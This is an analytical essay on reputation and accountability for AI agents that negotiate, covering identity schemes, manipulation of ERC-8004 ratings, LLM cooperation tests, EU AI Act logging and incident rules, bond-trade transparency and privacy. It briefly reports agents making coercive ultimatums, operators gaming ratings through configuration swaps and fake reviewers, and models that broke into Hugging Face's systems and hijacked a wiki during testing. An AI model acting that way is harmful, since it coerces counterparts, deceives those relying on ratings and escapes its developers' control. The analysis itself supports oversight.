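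The dues waste a share *α*/(2 − *α*) of what full cooperation would produce. That share is about 5% in this example and would be about 14% if a quarter of players left each period, so the waste could be considerable in a market where developers constantly launch new agents. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does appreciably better in a large population where mistakes happen. Airports that can't tell a new agent from an old offender would therefore be right to ask strangers for prepayment or give them worse slots, even though most strangers have done nothing wrong.

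A fee for each new name could replace the dues without waste, since someone else receives the money. But a fee high enough to deter wealthy players may exclude poor ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, losing a unit of money matters a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones. If a tenth of players leave each period, the fee has to be about 111 to stop wealthy players from cheating and coming back under a new name, while a poor player expects to earn only 10 from a lifetime of cooperation. A deposit that only offenders forfeit would be fairer, though someone has to judge the offences. *Tempting the Agent* also favours financial penalties, because an AI agent can build up a valuable reputation and still abandon its identity after misconduct.

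Friedman and Resnick's own solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" name. An intermediary checks who each applicant is and gives them only one such name per "arena", such as a group of related forums. Nobody has to use one, but other players refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't. The intermediary can sign the name without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. It then knows that the airline has a name but not which one, so the airline can have a lasting reputation without revealing who it is.

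How split the agent's reputation is depends on the size of the arena. The agent brings the same record to all 40 of its counterparts if they belong to one arena, but if each counterpart is its own arena, the agent can have 40 separate names and a reputation as split as before. The intermediary would also have to check who owns whom, because a company can easily set up a subsidiary and apply again.

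### Linking an agent to someone who can answer for it

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how such checks could work for AI agents. Identity binding means verifying the identity of a person or company, then linking it to an agent or to the agent's actions, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. To limit the loss of privacy, a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and reveal it only when someone has a valid claim.

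An agent ID uniquely identifies one agent instance, meaning one running copy of an agent with its own user, tools and history. The ID can carry certificates, for example about which tools the agent can use or how closely people supervise it. The login tokens agents use today work with one service at a time. They can't link an agent's conduct with one counterpart to its conduct with another, or trace a helper agent back to the agent that created it. An ID that every counterpart recognises could do both.

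However, an instance is too small a unit for reputation. The airline could start a fresh instance for each of 40 airports, each with a valid ID and no history. The airports need an ID that can be traced to the airline, or at least to a permanent pseudonym for it. Chan and colleagues do not settle when an ID should identify the user.

Certificates can mislead too. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without making the checks it claimed to. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. Sites that visitors had reason to doubt probably had the most to gain from a certificate, and the same could be true of aggressive agents.

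### Can an agent with replaceable parts have a reputation?

Even a permanent name may be a poor guide to how an agent will behave. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation can't work for language-model agents. An agent combines a model, a system prompt, a memory, tools and the software that connects them, and its operator can replace any of these without changing its name. Its old ratings then describe a combination that no longer exists. The agent also learns nothing lasting from a bad rating, because its model stays fixed while it runs and its operator can wipe its memory.

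Hu and colleagues describe several ways to exploit this. An operator can earn good ratings with one configuration and quietly switch to another, or discard a bad name and run the same agent under a new one. Someone else can imitate a trusted agent by training a model on its answers, then alter the copy and profit from the resemblance. An agent could build up a good record within hours through many tiny deals, then use it to cheat in a big one.

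The natural reply is that the reputation should belong to the principal. The airline chooses its agent's model and instructions, and it loses business when airports refuse to deal with it. This can deter ultimatums even if the agent fears and remembers nothing. If the airline swaps a polite prompt for an aggressive one and the agent issues an ultimatum, the ultimatum goes on the airline's record and stays there after the airline replaces the agent. Companies likewise keep their reputations when their staff change. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the shareholders and executives who bear a company's losses, but an airline that negotiates through an AI agent still has both.

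They accept that holding the operator responsible works for today's services, whose operators are easy to identify, but they expect it to fail as agents delegate more. In a long chain of agents, a person may take the blame for conduct they barely understood or controlled. Some agents may have no principal at all, for example because another agent created them or their owner abandoned them while they were still running.

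Long chains seem to be a less serious problem for deterrence than for fairness. If the airline is held responsible for threats made by agents it hires, it has a reason to choose them carefully. Agents without a principal are a harder case, but counterparts could treat them like any stranger without a lasting name and demand a deposit first. The reply therefore works well for companies that bargain through their own agents, but less well for a market full of agents that nobody is responsible for.

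Hu and colleagues would prefer to constrain and monitor agents as they act. They also propose to bind an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory resets its reputation. That would stop an operator from exploiting ratings earned by an earlier configuration, but an airline with a bad record could clear it by editing one line of its agent's prompt. Honest companies would also lose their good records with every routine update. It would be better to keep a record of the principal's threats and broken promises that survives every change, and a separate record of the agent's skill that applies only to the configuration that earned it.

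In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that identifies both an agent's principal and its program. They argue that the principal must bear responsibility because AI systems have no legal standing of their own. The agent checks its operator's biometric data, and a blockchain entry links the agent to its owner. The agent then gives its counterpart a cryptographic proof that it is running the registered program, without revealing how it is set up. An operator who swapped the program could no longer produce a valid proof.

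This design probably suits one person's shopping agent better than an airline's agent, which many employees may control. A proof about the agent's own program also doesn't by itself show what happens inside a language model that another company hosts.

### How ERC-8004 records identities and ratings

The ERC-8004 standard already combines agent identities with public ratings. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every identity and rating event on all three blockchains up to 13 May, and reports 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

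Each blockchain has its own set of three registries. The Identity Registry gives an agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. The Reputation Registry stores ratings from clients, each with a number and up to two tags for what it measures. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a validator that repeats the task and has money at stake. Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of the Validation Registry on any of the three blockchains.

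An agent can't delete its ratings, unlike the players in Pei's model, who erased their bad entries. Even if a reviewer withdraws a rating, it stays visible with a flag. But an agent can register again under a new number, and an owner can transfer an identity, ratings included, to someone else. The blockchain shows the transfer, so a careful counterpart could ignore the older ratings.

Most of the registered identities don't seem to belong to working agents. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

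### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score has to meet before counterparts can rely on it:

1. The ratings behind it measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few hostile ratings can't move it very far.
3. Each rating reflects a real dealing that others can verify.
4. Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator could gain.

They concluded that the Reputation Registry met none of them.

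Reviewers used the rating number for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Ratings with the same tag could be on different scales. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, but about a quarter of them were 86 or higher.

The registry offers a plain average and accepts almost any number, so one hostile rating can sharply lower an agent's score. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

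Limiting ratings to a maximum of *v*ₘₐₓ would prevent this, but someone could still raise a score with several top ratings. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and its owner wants an average of *τ*. After *k* extra ratings of *v*ₘₐₓ, the average is (*nm* + *kv*ₘₐₓ)/(*n* + *k*). Setting this equal to *τ* gives

*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(*v*ₘₐₓ − *τ*),

rounded up to a whole number. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs 4 × 5/10 = 2 ratings of 100 to reach 90. On each of the three blockchains, the median agent needed only one.

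At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Reviewers may have had real dealings without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also looked at payments on Base. Only 6.2% of the reviewers there had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 payments use. The registry doesn't check any evidence that reviewers attach, and on Base the ratings with a claimed proof of payment were as likely to look fraudulent as those without.

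A reviewer pays only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median cost of raising an agent's score to 90 ranged from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum. Agents on Base whose payments could be traced had received a median of $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of manipulating a score there. The gap would be far larger for an agent that negotiates landing fees.

### Reviewers who share a paymaster

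Security researchers use the term "Sybil identities" for the many false identities one party runs to distort ratings or escape a bad record. ERC-8004's only built-in protection against them is that an agent's owner or authorised operator can't rate it, and an owner can get around this by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues looked for such accounts by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account and grouping the reviewers whose funding led back to the same source.

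| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

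The flagged shares may include some honest reviewers, because strangers could get their first funds from the same source, such as an exchange. But the behaviour of the largest groups is hard to explain innocently. On BSC, 20 accounts with the same first funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings there. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them then did nothing more.

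Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BSC.

Reputations also stayed separate on each blockchain. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base and found a correlation of 0.05. For 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base, it was 0.14. Neither correlation was statistically significant. A counterpart who checks one blockchain therefore learns almost nothing about an agent's standing on another. The low correlations aren't good evidence that agents behaved well on one blockchain and badly on another, because scores made up largely of suspect ratings would differ anyway. Xiong and colleagues advise against merging the scores until each registry is sound, since manipulation on the weakest one would then spread to the others.

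### Defences, and how averages hide a bully

ERC-8004's specification doesn't present the raw average as a trustworthy score, and it offers three safeguards. Anyone who requests a summary must choose which reviewers to count, they can limit the summary to one tag, and outside services can calculate better scores. Xiong and colleagues find gaps in all three. A newcomer can't reliably choose honest reviewers, because the services that would rate the reviewers don't exist yet. Ratings under the same tag can use different scales. Outside services still have to work with the same unverified ratings.

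They recommend six changes:

- a standard test of whether an identity belongs to a live agent
- a list of tags with fixed units and ranges, including one tag for an overall rating
- a median or trimmed average instead of a plain one, with a limit on how much each reviewer counts
- proof of a real payment or task for each rating, or at least separate totals for ratings with and without it
- a cost for influencing a score that rises with what is at stake, such as a deposit that dishonest reviewers lose
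- a default filter that treats accounts with the same funder or verified owner as one reviewer

Proof of payment would help, but an airline could create a few false customers that pay its own agent and then praise it. The airline would get the money back, minus fees. The proposed filter would make this harder, especially if it relied on verified owners, because an airline can hide a common source of funds more easily than it can obtain new legal identities.

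A more basic drawback of a median is that it can hide a split reputation. Suppose an agent gives ultimatums to five of its 40 counterparts, who each rate it 0, while the other 35 rate it 100. The average is 87.5, and ten false ratings of 100 would raise it to 90 for about three cents on Base. The median is already 100 without any false ratings. A median protects honest agents from a few malicious reviewers, but it also hides complaints from a few genuine victims, so an agent that picks its victims carefully would look perfect. Serious complaints should therefore appear separately from the score, with their evidence.

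A separate entry for threats would need its own common scale, because one airport might call any firm deadline an ultimatum while another might reserve the word for threats that would ruin it. A registry could avoid some of this disagreement by recording the circumstances of each threat instead of a label, so that readers could judge for themselves. Similarly, in Zhu and colleagues' experiments with gossip, simple good-or-bad signals couldn't fully replace messages written in five set tones, which gave agents more context about what the community expected. Written messages can contain lies, but the agents coped fairly well by comparing the gossip with their own experience.

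### Do language models act on what they read?

A sound record restrains an agent only if the agents it deals with respond to that record. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players contribute to a common pot. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. In the reputation version, players met new partners at random each round and could see what each partner had done in the previous three rounds. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

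The researchers scored each result on a scale from 0% (everyone defected) to 100% (everyone cooperated). Without history or other help, the models scored 7%. Seeing a partner's past moves raised this to 32%. When they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, they scored 23%, but the results varied so much that the extra information may have made no real difference. Playing repeatedly with the same partner raised the score to 59%, and contracts that made players pay each other depending on their moves raised it to 80%.

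In theory, reputation could have supported full cooperation in these games. The models punished bad behaviour, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. But they didn't reliably reward good behaviour, and cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history.

If agents in a real market treated strangers better than partners with good records, an offender would gain by changing its name, and honest agents would have little reason to build a reputation. But the experiment doesn't quite show that agents favor strangers, because players lacked a history only at the start of a game, when everyone was new. The models may simply have been more generous in the first round. A better test would introduce newcomers among established players.

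Zhu and colleagues got much higher cooperation from reasoning models that could gossip. Their agents received written judgements of each other and reviewed their own experience after each round, while the agents in *CoopEval* saw only a short list of moves. The games and models also differed, so it is hard to know how much the written judgements mattered. Neither experiment tested threats.

Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing reputation systems that state a social norm explicitly. An airport could do this for its own agent without waiting for better models. Its software could look up the other side before every negotiation, require a deposit from any agent without a record, and refuse to negotiate with any principal that has an unresolved complaint about an ultimatum. Because the software would apply these rules, the agent couldn't misread the record or make an exception for a particular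 deal.

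## Legal duties to keep and report records

Checking a counterpart's record before a negotiation helps only if somebody has recorded the bad conduct. Victims may prefer to stay silent, and offenders won't report themselves. The law can require records anyway, but under most existing duties the information goes to an authority, not to the offender's next counterpart.

A duty to keep a log preserves evidence for a later dispute but does not inform other counterparts. A duty to show the log on request lets an authority see what happened, if it has a reason to ask. A duty to report certain events unasked lets the authority learn of them even when it suspects nothing. Under either of the last two duties, other counterparts find out only if the authority tells them.

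Fines can deter even if the authority keeps its findings private, but they may have to be large. In the example of the 40 counterparts, a harsh demand left the agent 6 units ahead. If the authority examines one negotiation in a hundred, the fine must be at least 600 units to cancel that gain, which is 60 times what the demand brought in. The authority can also fine only illegal demands, and much hard bargaining is legal.

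### The EU's rules on logs

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main record-keeping duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it at work.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, and events that help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article lists minimum contents, such as when each use began and ended, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't require any system to keep the text of its messages.

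Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months if they control them. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is much longer than the 30 days a model provider might keep a conversation, but a supplier that renegotiates once a year could find that last year's log is gone.

Article 21 lets an authority obtain the logs from the provider by making a reasoned request, and Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with authorities. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and a second supplier has no right to see any of this information.

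None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Sharif's proposed log format, published a month later, still gives the old start date of 2 August 2026.

| Provision | Duty | Who can learn what happened | Applies from |
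|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system can log events automatically | Whoever holds the log | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 19 | The provider keeps logs for at least six months | The provider, and authorities on request | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26 | The deployer keeps logs for at least six months and passes on news of serious incidents | The deployer, the provider and authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
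| Article 73 | The provider reports serious incidents | National authorities and the European Commission | 2 August 2026, with a complication |

The earlier of the two postponed dates applies to systems with a listed high-risk use, such as recruitment, and the later one applies to AI in regulated products, such as lifts. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same system. Developers change AI agents often, so many agents would probably lose the exemption before long, but a company could delay a major redesign to keep it.

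The Omnibus did not change the start date of Article 73, which has applied since August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed. It seems more natural to read the Act as having no high-risk systems until December 2027, so that nobody has to report under Article 73 before then, though a regulator could argue otherwise.

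### A purchasing agent that threatens a supplier

Suppose a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent tells a small supplier's agent that it will cancel every order unless prices fall by 20%, and the supplier gives in. The manufacturer's other suppliers, who negotiate next month, would like to know about the threat.

The AI Act probably doesn't require a log when an agent buys parts from another company. Its requirements depend on how an agent is used, so *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) sorts agents into nine kinds of deployment, each with its own legal triggers. The high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit, but not buying parts from another company.

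A purchasing agent that picks freelancers could count as high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses covers access to self-employment. One that buys equipment for a power grid probably wouldn't. The list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Omnibus narrowed that category, and a system that only makes a service more efficient or automates a task doesn't have a safety function.

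Even if the agent were high-risk and every rule applied, its provider would have to report the ultimatum only if it were a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the criteria for a serious incident, and the ultimatum meets almost none of them.

The duty to report applies only if there is an incident or a malfunction. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. If the manufacturer told its agent to make the threat, the agent performed as intended. If the agent came up with the threat by itself, that might count as "unexpected system behaviour", one of the draft's examples.

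The event also has to lead to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, which the draft limits to significant interference on a large scale
- serious harm to property or the environment

Lower prices don't fit any of them. Under the draft, damage to property counts if it leaves the property unusable for its purpose, and a supplier with thinner margins still has a working factory. Even if the manufacturer carried out its threat and a water company ran short of parts, the disruption would have to be irreversible to count, for example because a plant had to be rebuilt. An ultimatum that succeeds is especially unlikely to be reportable, because the supplier gives in before anything is damaged or disrupted.

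If the provider did have to report, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives it up to 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident involves critical infrastructure or certain breaches that affect people in several countries. The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and the Commission also has to be told. The article doesn't list the other suppliers as recipients.

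In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the draft for assuming that one system causes each incident. Their example is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and pushed prices up without any explicit agreement. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* likewise concentrates on agents from different organisations, because nobody can see everything they do together.

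Covering such interactions would be sensible, but it wouldn't cover the purchasing agent's threat, which clearly came from that agent alone. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also complain that the draft gives users, researchers and other third parties no structured way to report an incident. This matters more here, because it leaves the supplier relying on the offender's side to report the threat. The complaint is slightly overstated, since Article 85 lets any person or company complain to an authority about a suspected breach of the Act. But making an ultimatum isn't a breach, so the supplier would have to find something else that is.

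Older commercial law sometimes gives businesses a better way to learn who has broken the rules. A 2019 EU directive on unfair trading practices in the food supply chain bans larger buyers from threatening to retaliate against smaller suppliers who exercise their legal rights. A supplier can complain confidentially to a national authority, which has the power to publish its decisions. These rules apply whether a person or an AI agent made the threat. The ban is narrow, since a plain demand for lower prices may be legal, but published decisions can show other suppliers which buyer broke it.

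### What model providers have to report

Article 55 separately requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. This duty already applies, and two cases from 2026 show how it works.

On 16 July the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI told the AI Office as well as the public (2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). They think this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

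OpenAI also filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points to two weaknesses in the reporting system. First, Article 55 doesn't apply until a model is on the market, and the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased research model. Second, a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the wiki takeover.

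Both cases involved agents doing things their developer didn't want. The provider of the purchasing agent's model might hold the text of all the agent's negotiations, but would have no reason to treat an ultimatum from a paying customer as a serious incident. The EU's code of practice for model providers recognises risks that arise only when agents interact, but according to Gardhouse, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, it doesn't explain how to reduce them or whether that is the provider's job.

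Few other places have a comparable duty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had made such reports compulsory by July 2025. California followed with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The office is due to publish yearly summaries from 2027, but the details will be anonymised and combined, so readers may learn how often incidents happened but not who was involved.

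### Letting the other agent report

Chan and colleagues include incident reporting in their proposals for agent infrastructure. People could file reports, and so could agents that deal with other agents. This would let the side that received a threat report it. For example, a supplier's agent that received an ultimatum could forward it to a registry within seconds.

The effect of a reporting duty would depend heavily on who received the reports. The company that provides the purchasing agent could fix a fault in it, but might prefer not to disclose a customer's bad behaviour. An authority could investigate, but only a registry open to other suppliers would directly combine the agent's separate reputations. The intermediary that Chan and colleagues would trust with the identities behind agents would be a good recipient, because it could recognise that complaints about 40 differently named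 agents all concerned the same manufacturer.

Reports that take a second to write are also easy to fake in bulk, so the registry would need the signed messages or a deposit from whoever complains. Some suppliers would still switch the feature off for fear of losing the customer. Confidential reporting, which Fernández Ashman and colleagues want for AI incidents, might reassure them, but a manufacturer that has threatened only one supplier this month will know who complained. A registry could wait until it had several complaints about the same company before publishing any. That would protect the first victim but leave the next one without a warning.

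### Guidance in the United States, Britain and Singapore

Guidance on agents in these countries mostly concerns supervising one's own agents. In a February 2026 concept paper on agents' identities and permissions, the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST asked how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way and how a log could tie each action to a person's authorisation. The paper was a consultation and set no rules. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, suggested in its 2026 oversight report that firms consider how to track what their agents do and decide.

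Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit what agents can do, keep people accountable for them, and monitor them once they are in use. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority has issued guidance for businesses whose agents deal with consumers. As Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* describes the guidance, businesses should tell customers they are dealing with an agent if this might affect their decisions. Businesses should also design agents to comply with consumer law and monitor the agents' performance.

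All of this will probably lead to more logs, because it is hard to monitor an agent without them. But the manufacturer could follow all of this advice and keep an excellent log of its ultimatum without showing it to anyone. The British guidance wouldn't cover the negotiation anyway, because the supplier is a business.

### How TRACE made private bond trades visible

US corporate bonds offer a precedent for going further. Most are traded privately between a dealer and a customer, and before 2002 a customer often could not find out what others had paid for the same bond that day. A dealer could charge one customer a fair price and another a much worse one, much as an agent can treat its counterparts differently.

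In July 2002 FINRA's predecessor launched the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine, or TRACE. Dealers must report each trade in a covered bond, including the price, the amount, the time and whether they bought or sold. The deadline was 75 minutes at first, and 15 minutes from July 2005. When two dealers trade with each other, both must report, so if one doesn't, the other's report has no match. When a dealer trades with a customer, only the dealer reports.

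TRACE publishes most of this as soon as it arrives, but it doesn't name the dealer and it masks the size of large trades. Trades above $5 million in safer, investment-grade bonds appear as "5MM+", and trades above $1 million in riskier, high-yield bonds appear as "1MM+". TRACE publishes the exact sizes months later. A dealer that has just bought $30 million of a bond needs time to resell it, and rivals who knew the amount could hold out for a lower price. A dealer that expected this would offer the original seller less.

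### What happened to costs and trading

Customers' trading costs fell after TRACE launched. Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006), in *Market transparency, liquidity externalities, and institutional trading costs in corporate bonds*, studied insurance companies' trades before and after the launch. Costs dropped by about 50% for bonds that TRACE covered and about 20% for bonds that it didn't. They argue that published prices also helped investors value similar bonds. If the 20% drop instead reflects a general improvement in the market, TRACE's effect was smaller but still large. Edwards, Harris and Piwowar (2007), in *Corporate Bond Market Transaction Costs and Transparency*, used records of all trades and also found that costs fell once a bond's prices became public.

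*Transparency and Liquidity* (Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri, 2007) offers a cleaner comparison, between 120 bonds with a middling credit rating whose trades TRACE began publishing and similar bonds whose trades stayed private. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices narrowed for the newly public bonds, except on very large trades. It didn't change for bonds that rarely traded, and trading volume didn't rise.

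The clearest evidence of harm comes from *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2013), which uses the staged addition of bonds to TRACE to measure its effects. In the final stage, which was mostly high-yield bonds, the spread of prices within a day fell by 24.7%, but trading activity fell by 41.3%. Dealers who earn less on each trade may be less willing to hold risky bonds that are hard to resell, which leaves some investors unable to trade when they want to. A fall in trading that large is unlikely to be harmless, even if some of the lost trades were worth little to customers. *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market* (Bessembinder and Maxwell, 2008) adds that dealers shifted some of their business to loans and derivatives outside TRACE.

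With a similar feed for purchasing agents, the supplier could check whether other suppliers had really accepted a 20% cut, which would weaken a common bluff. The feed would work best for standard goods, because the price of one custom-made part is a poor guide to the price of another. Judging by the bond market, it could also reduce trade in such unusual goods. It wouldn't identify the manufacturer, and it wouldn't reveal the ultimatum, because TRACE records what the parties agreed and not how they negotiated.

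FINRA sees the dealers' names, so it can compare how one dealer treats all its customers, which no single customer can do. If it disciplines a dealer for overcharging, the case appears under the dealer's name on BrokerCheck, a free website where anyone can look up a firm. Customers therefore see anonymous prices within minutes but learn an offender's name only after an investigation. An authority that collected agents' negotiations could do the same, but it would need the messages as well as the prices, and companies would have much stronger reasons to object to that.

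## Privacy, trade secrets and competition

Companies would object to handing over their agents' messages. They would still have reason to object if the messages were left out, because a record of who dealt with whom, how often and when can reveal a firm's plans.

### What a list of dealings reveals

Firms that import goods into the United States already appear in a record of this kind. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, describes a daily release of data from ships' cargo declarations, which anyone can buy unless the parties have asked for confidentiality. The fields listed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) include the shipper's name and address, arrival date, quantity and weight, but not the price. Data brokers index these records by company and sell subscriptions. Great Lakes Customs Law's *Your Competitors Can See Your Imports* warns that competitors use the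 records to see when a firm switches suppliers and to approach the same factories.

A shared log of agents' dealings would let rivals do this sooner. Suppose a manufacturer buys battery cells from supplier A, and a public log shows only the parties to each dealing and the time:

| Month | Dealings with A | Dealings with B |
|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 0 |
| February | 20 | 3 |
| March | 12 | 9 |
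| April | 2 | 19 |

Supplier B offers battery cells, and anyone can read its agent card. In February a rival sees three dealings between the manufacturer and B, probably for samples or a trial order. By the end of March the rival can be fairly sure, without reading any messages, that the manufacturer is replacing A, because the monthly total of dealings has hardly changed. It can then offer to buy A's soon-to-be-idle capacity at a low price, or book B's spare capacity so that the manufacturer runs short.

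Encrypted traffic leaks similar information to anyone who can watch the network. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, built nine kinds of job from A2A's official sample agents and recorded only the endpoints, times, sizes and directions of the messages. Across 270 runs, a simple classifier identified the kind of job 67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. With only the first 30% of a job, it was right 37% of the time. But it mostly recognised combinations of agents it had seen before, and its accuracy fell to 18% on new ones. The danger is therefore greatest for routine dealings, which probably make up most of a company's purchasing.

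In a closed test, Dangol also showed that an observer could use such a prediction to bid ahead of a victim. The victim's agent completed a preparatory step and then bid for one of several items. The observer guessed the item from the traffic in the preparatory step and bid first. It won nearly every valuable round, while a competitor choosing at random won 17%.

Some companies can already watch a good deal of this traffic. Dangol found that connections to 75% of the 1,424 public MCP endpoints in a registry pass through the networks of Cloudflare, Amazon or Google, although each company sees only the connections that pass through its own network. A public log with one line per dealing would hold less detail than this traffic, but every competitor could read it for as long as the log existed.

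### The cost of knowing who is behind an agent

A log could use lasting pseudonyms, but these would protect the manufacturer poorly, because each supplier learns the manufacturer's pseudonym when they deal. The supplier can then look up all the manufacturer's other dealings or tell a rival which pseudonym to watch. A new pseudonym for every dealing would prevent this, but it would also give a bully a clean record each time. Dangol accepts that a reputation system that tracks everyone's dealings is incompatible with identifiers that nobody can link.

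Honest principals also have reasons to stay anonymous. In the 1960s Disney bought land for its Florida resort through shell companies, because sellers would have asked for more if they had known who the buyer was. If a hospital's agent has to identify itself, sellers who know the hospital can't wait may quote higher prices. One lasting identity could also link an individual's pharmacy order to their consultation with a divorce lawyer.

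Identity checks also cost money, and a sole trader has fewer dealings than an airline to spread that cost over. The intermediary that stores the results becomes a target for thieves, and a leak of its database would reveal who is behind every old entry made under a pseudonym. Friedman and Resnick's sealed-envelope signature avoids this because the intermediary never learns which pseudonym it has signed, but this also means the intermediary can't tell an authority who is behind an agent that has broken the law.

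### Erasing entries from a log that keeps everything

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, protects people, not companies, so an airline can't use it to have its record erased. It does cover sole traders, consumers whose agents shop for them, and employees whose names appear in messages. They can often demand that an organisation erase their data. A transparency log makes erasure difficult by design, because its keeper can't remove an entry without detection.

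The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, adopted its final guidance on a closely related conflict in July 2026. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) concern blockchains, but much of the reasoning should apply to other append-only logs. The main points for a record of agents' dealings are:

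- A public key or similar identifier is personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify a person, for example after a data breach.
- Technical impossibility is no excuse for ignoring a person's rights.
- An organisation can't assume that it may keep personal data for as long as the blockchain lasts. It has to delete the data or make them anonymous once they have served their purpose.
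- Organisations should prefer blockchains where an identifiable authority decides who takes part, and should consider other technology if they don't need such strong protection against changes.

Respondents to the consultation questioned whether public keys and wallet addresses are personal data and raised concerns about erasure (EDPB, 2026). The final guidance still treats these identifiers as personal data when they can be used to identify a person, and requires designers to plan for erasure from the start. ERC-8004 would be hard to bring into compliance where an agent's owner is an individual, because even a withdrawn rating stays visible on a public blockchain.

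Where a blockchain is necessary, the EDPB recommends keeping personal data off it and recording only a proof that the data exist. Someone can then delete the data, and readers can still use the remaining proof to verify the other entries. It can be less clear whether that proof is legally anonymous. The EDPB regards even a well-protected hash as personal data, though it accepts that nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data once the secret used to create it is deleted.

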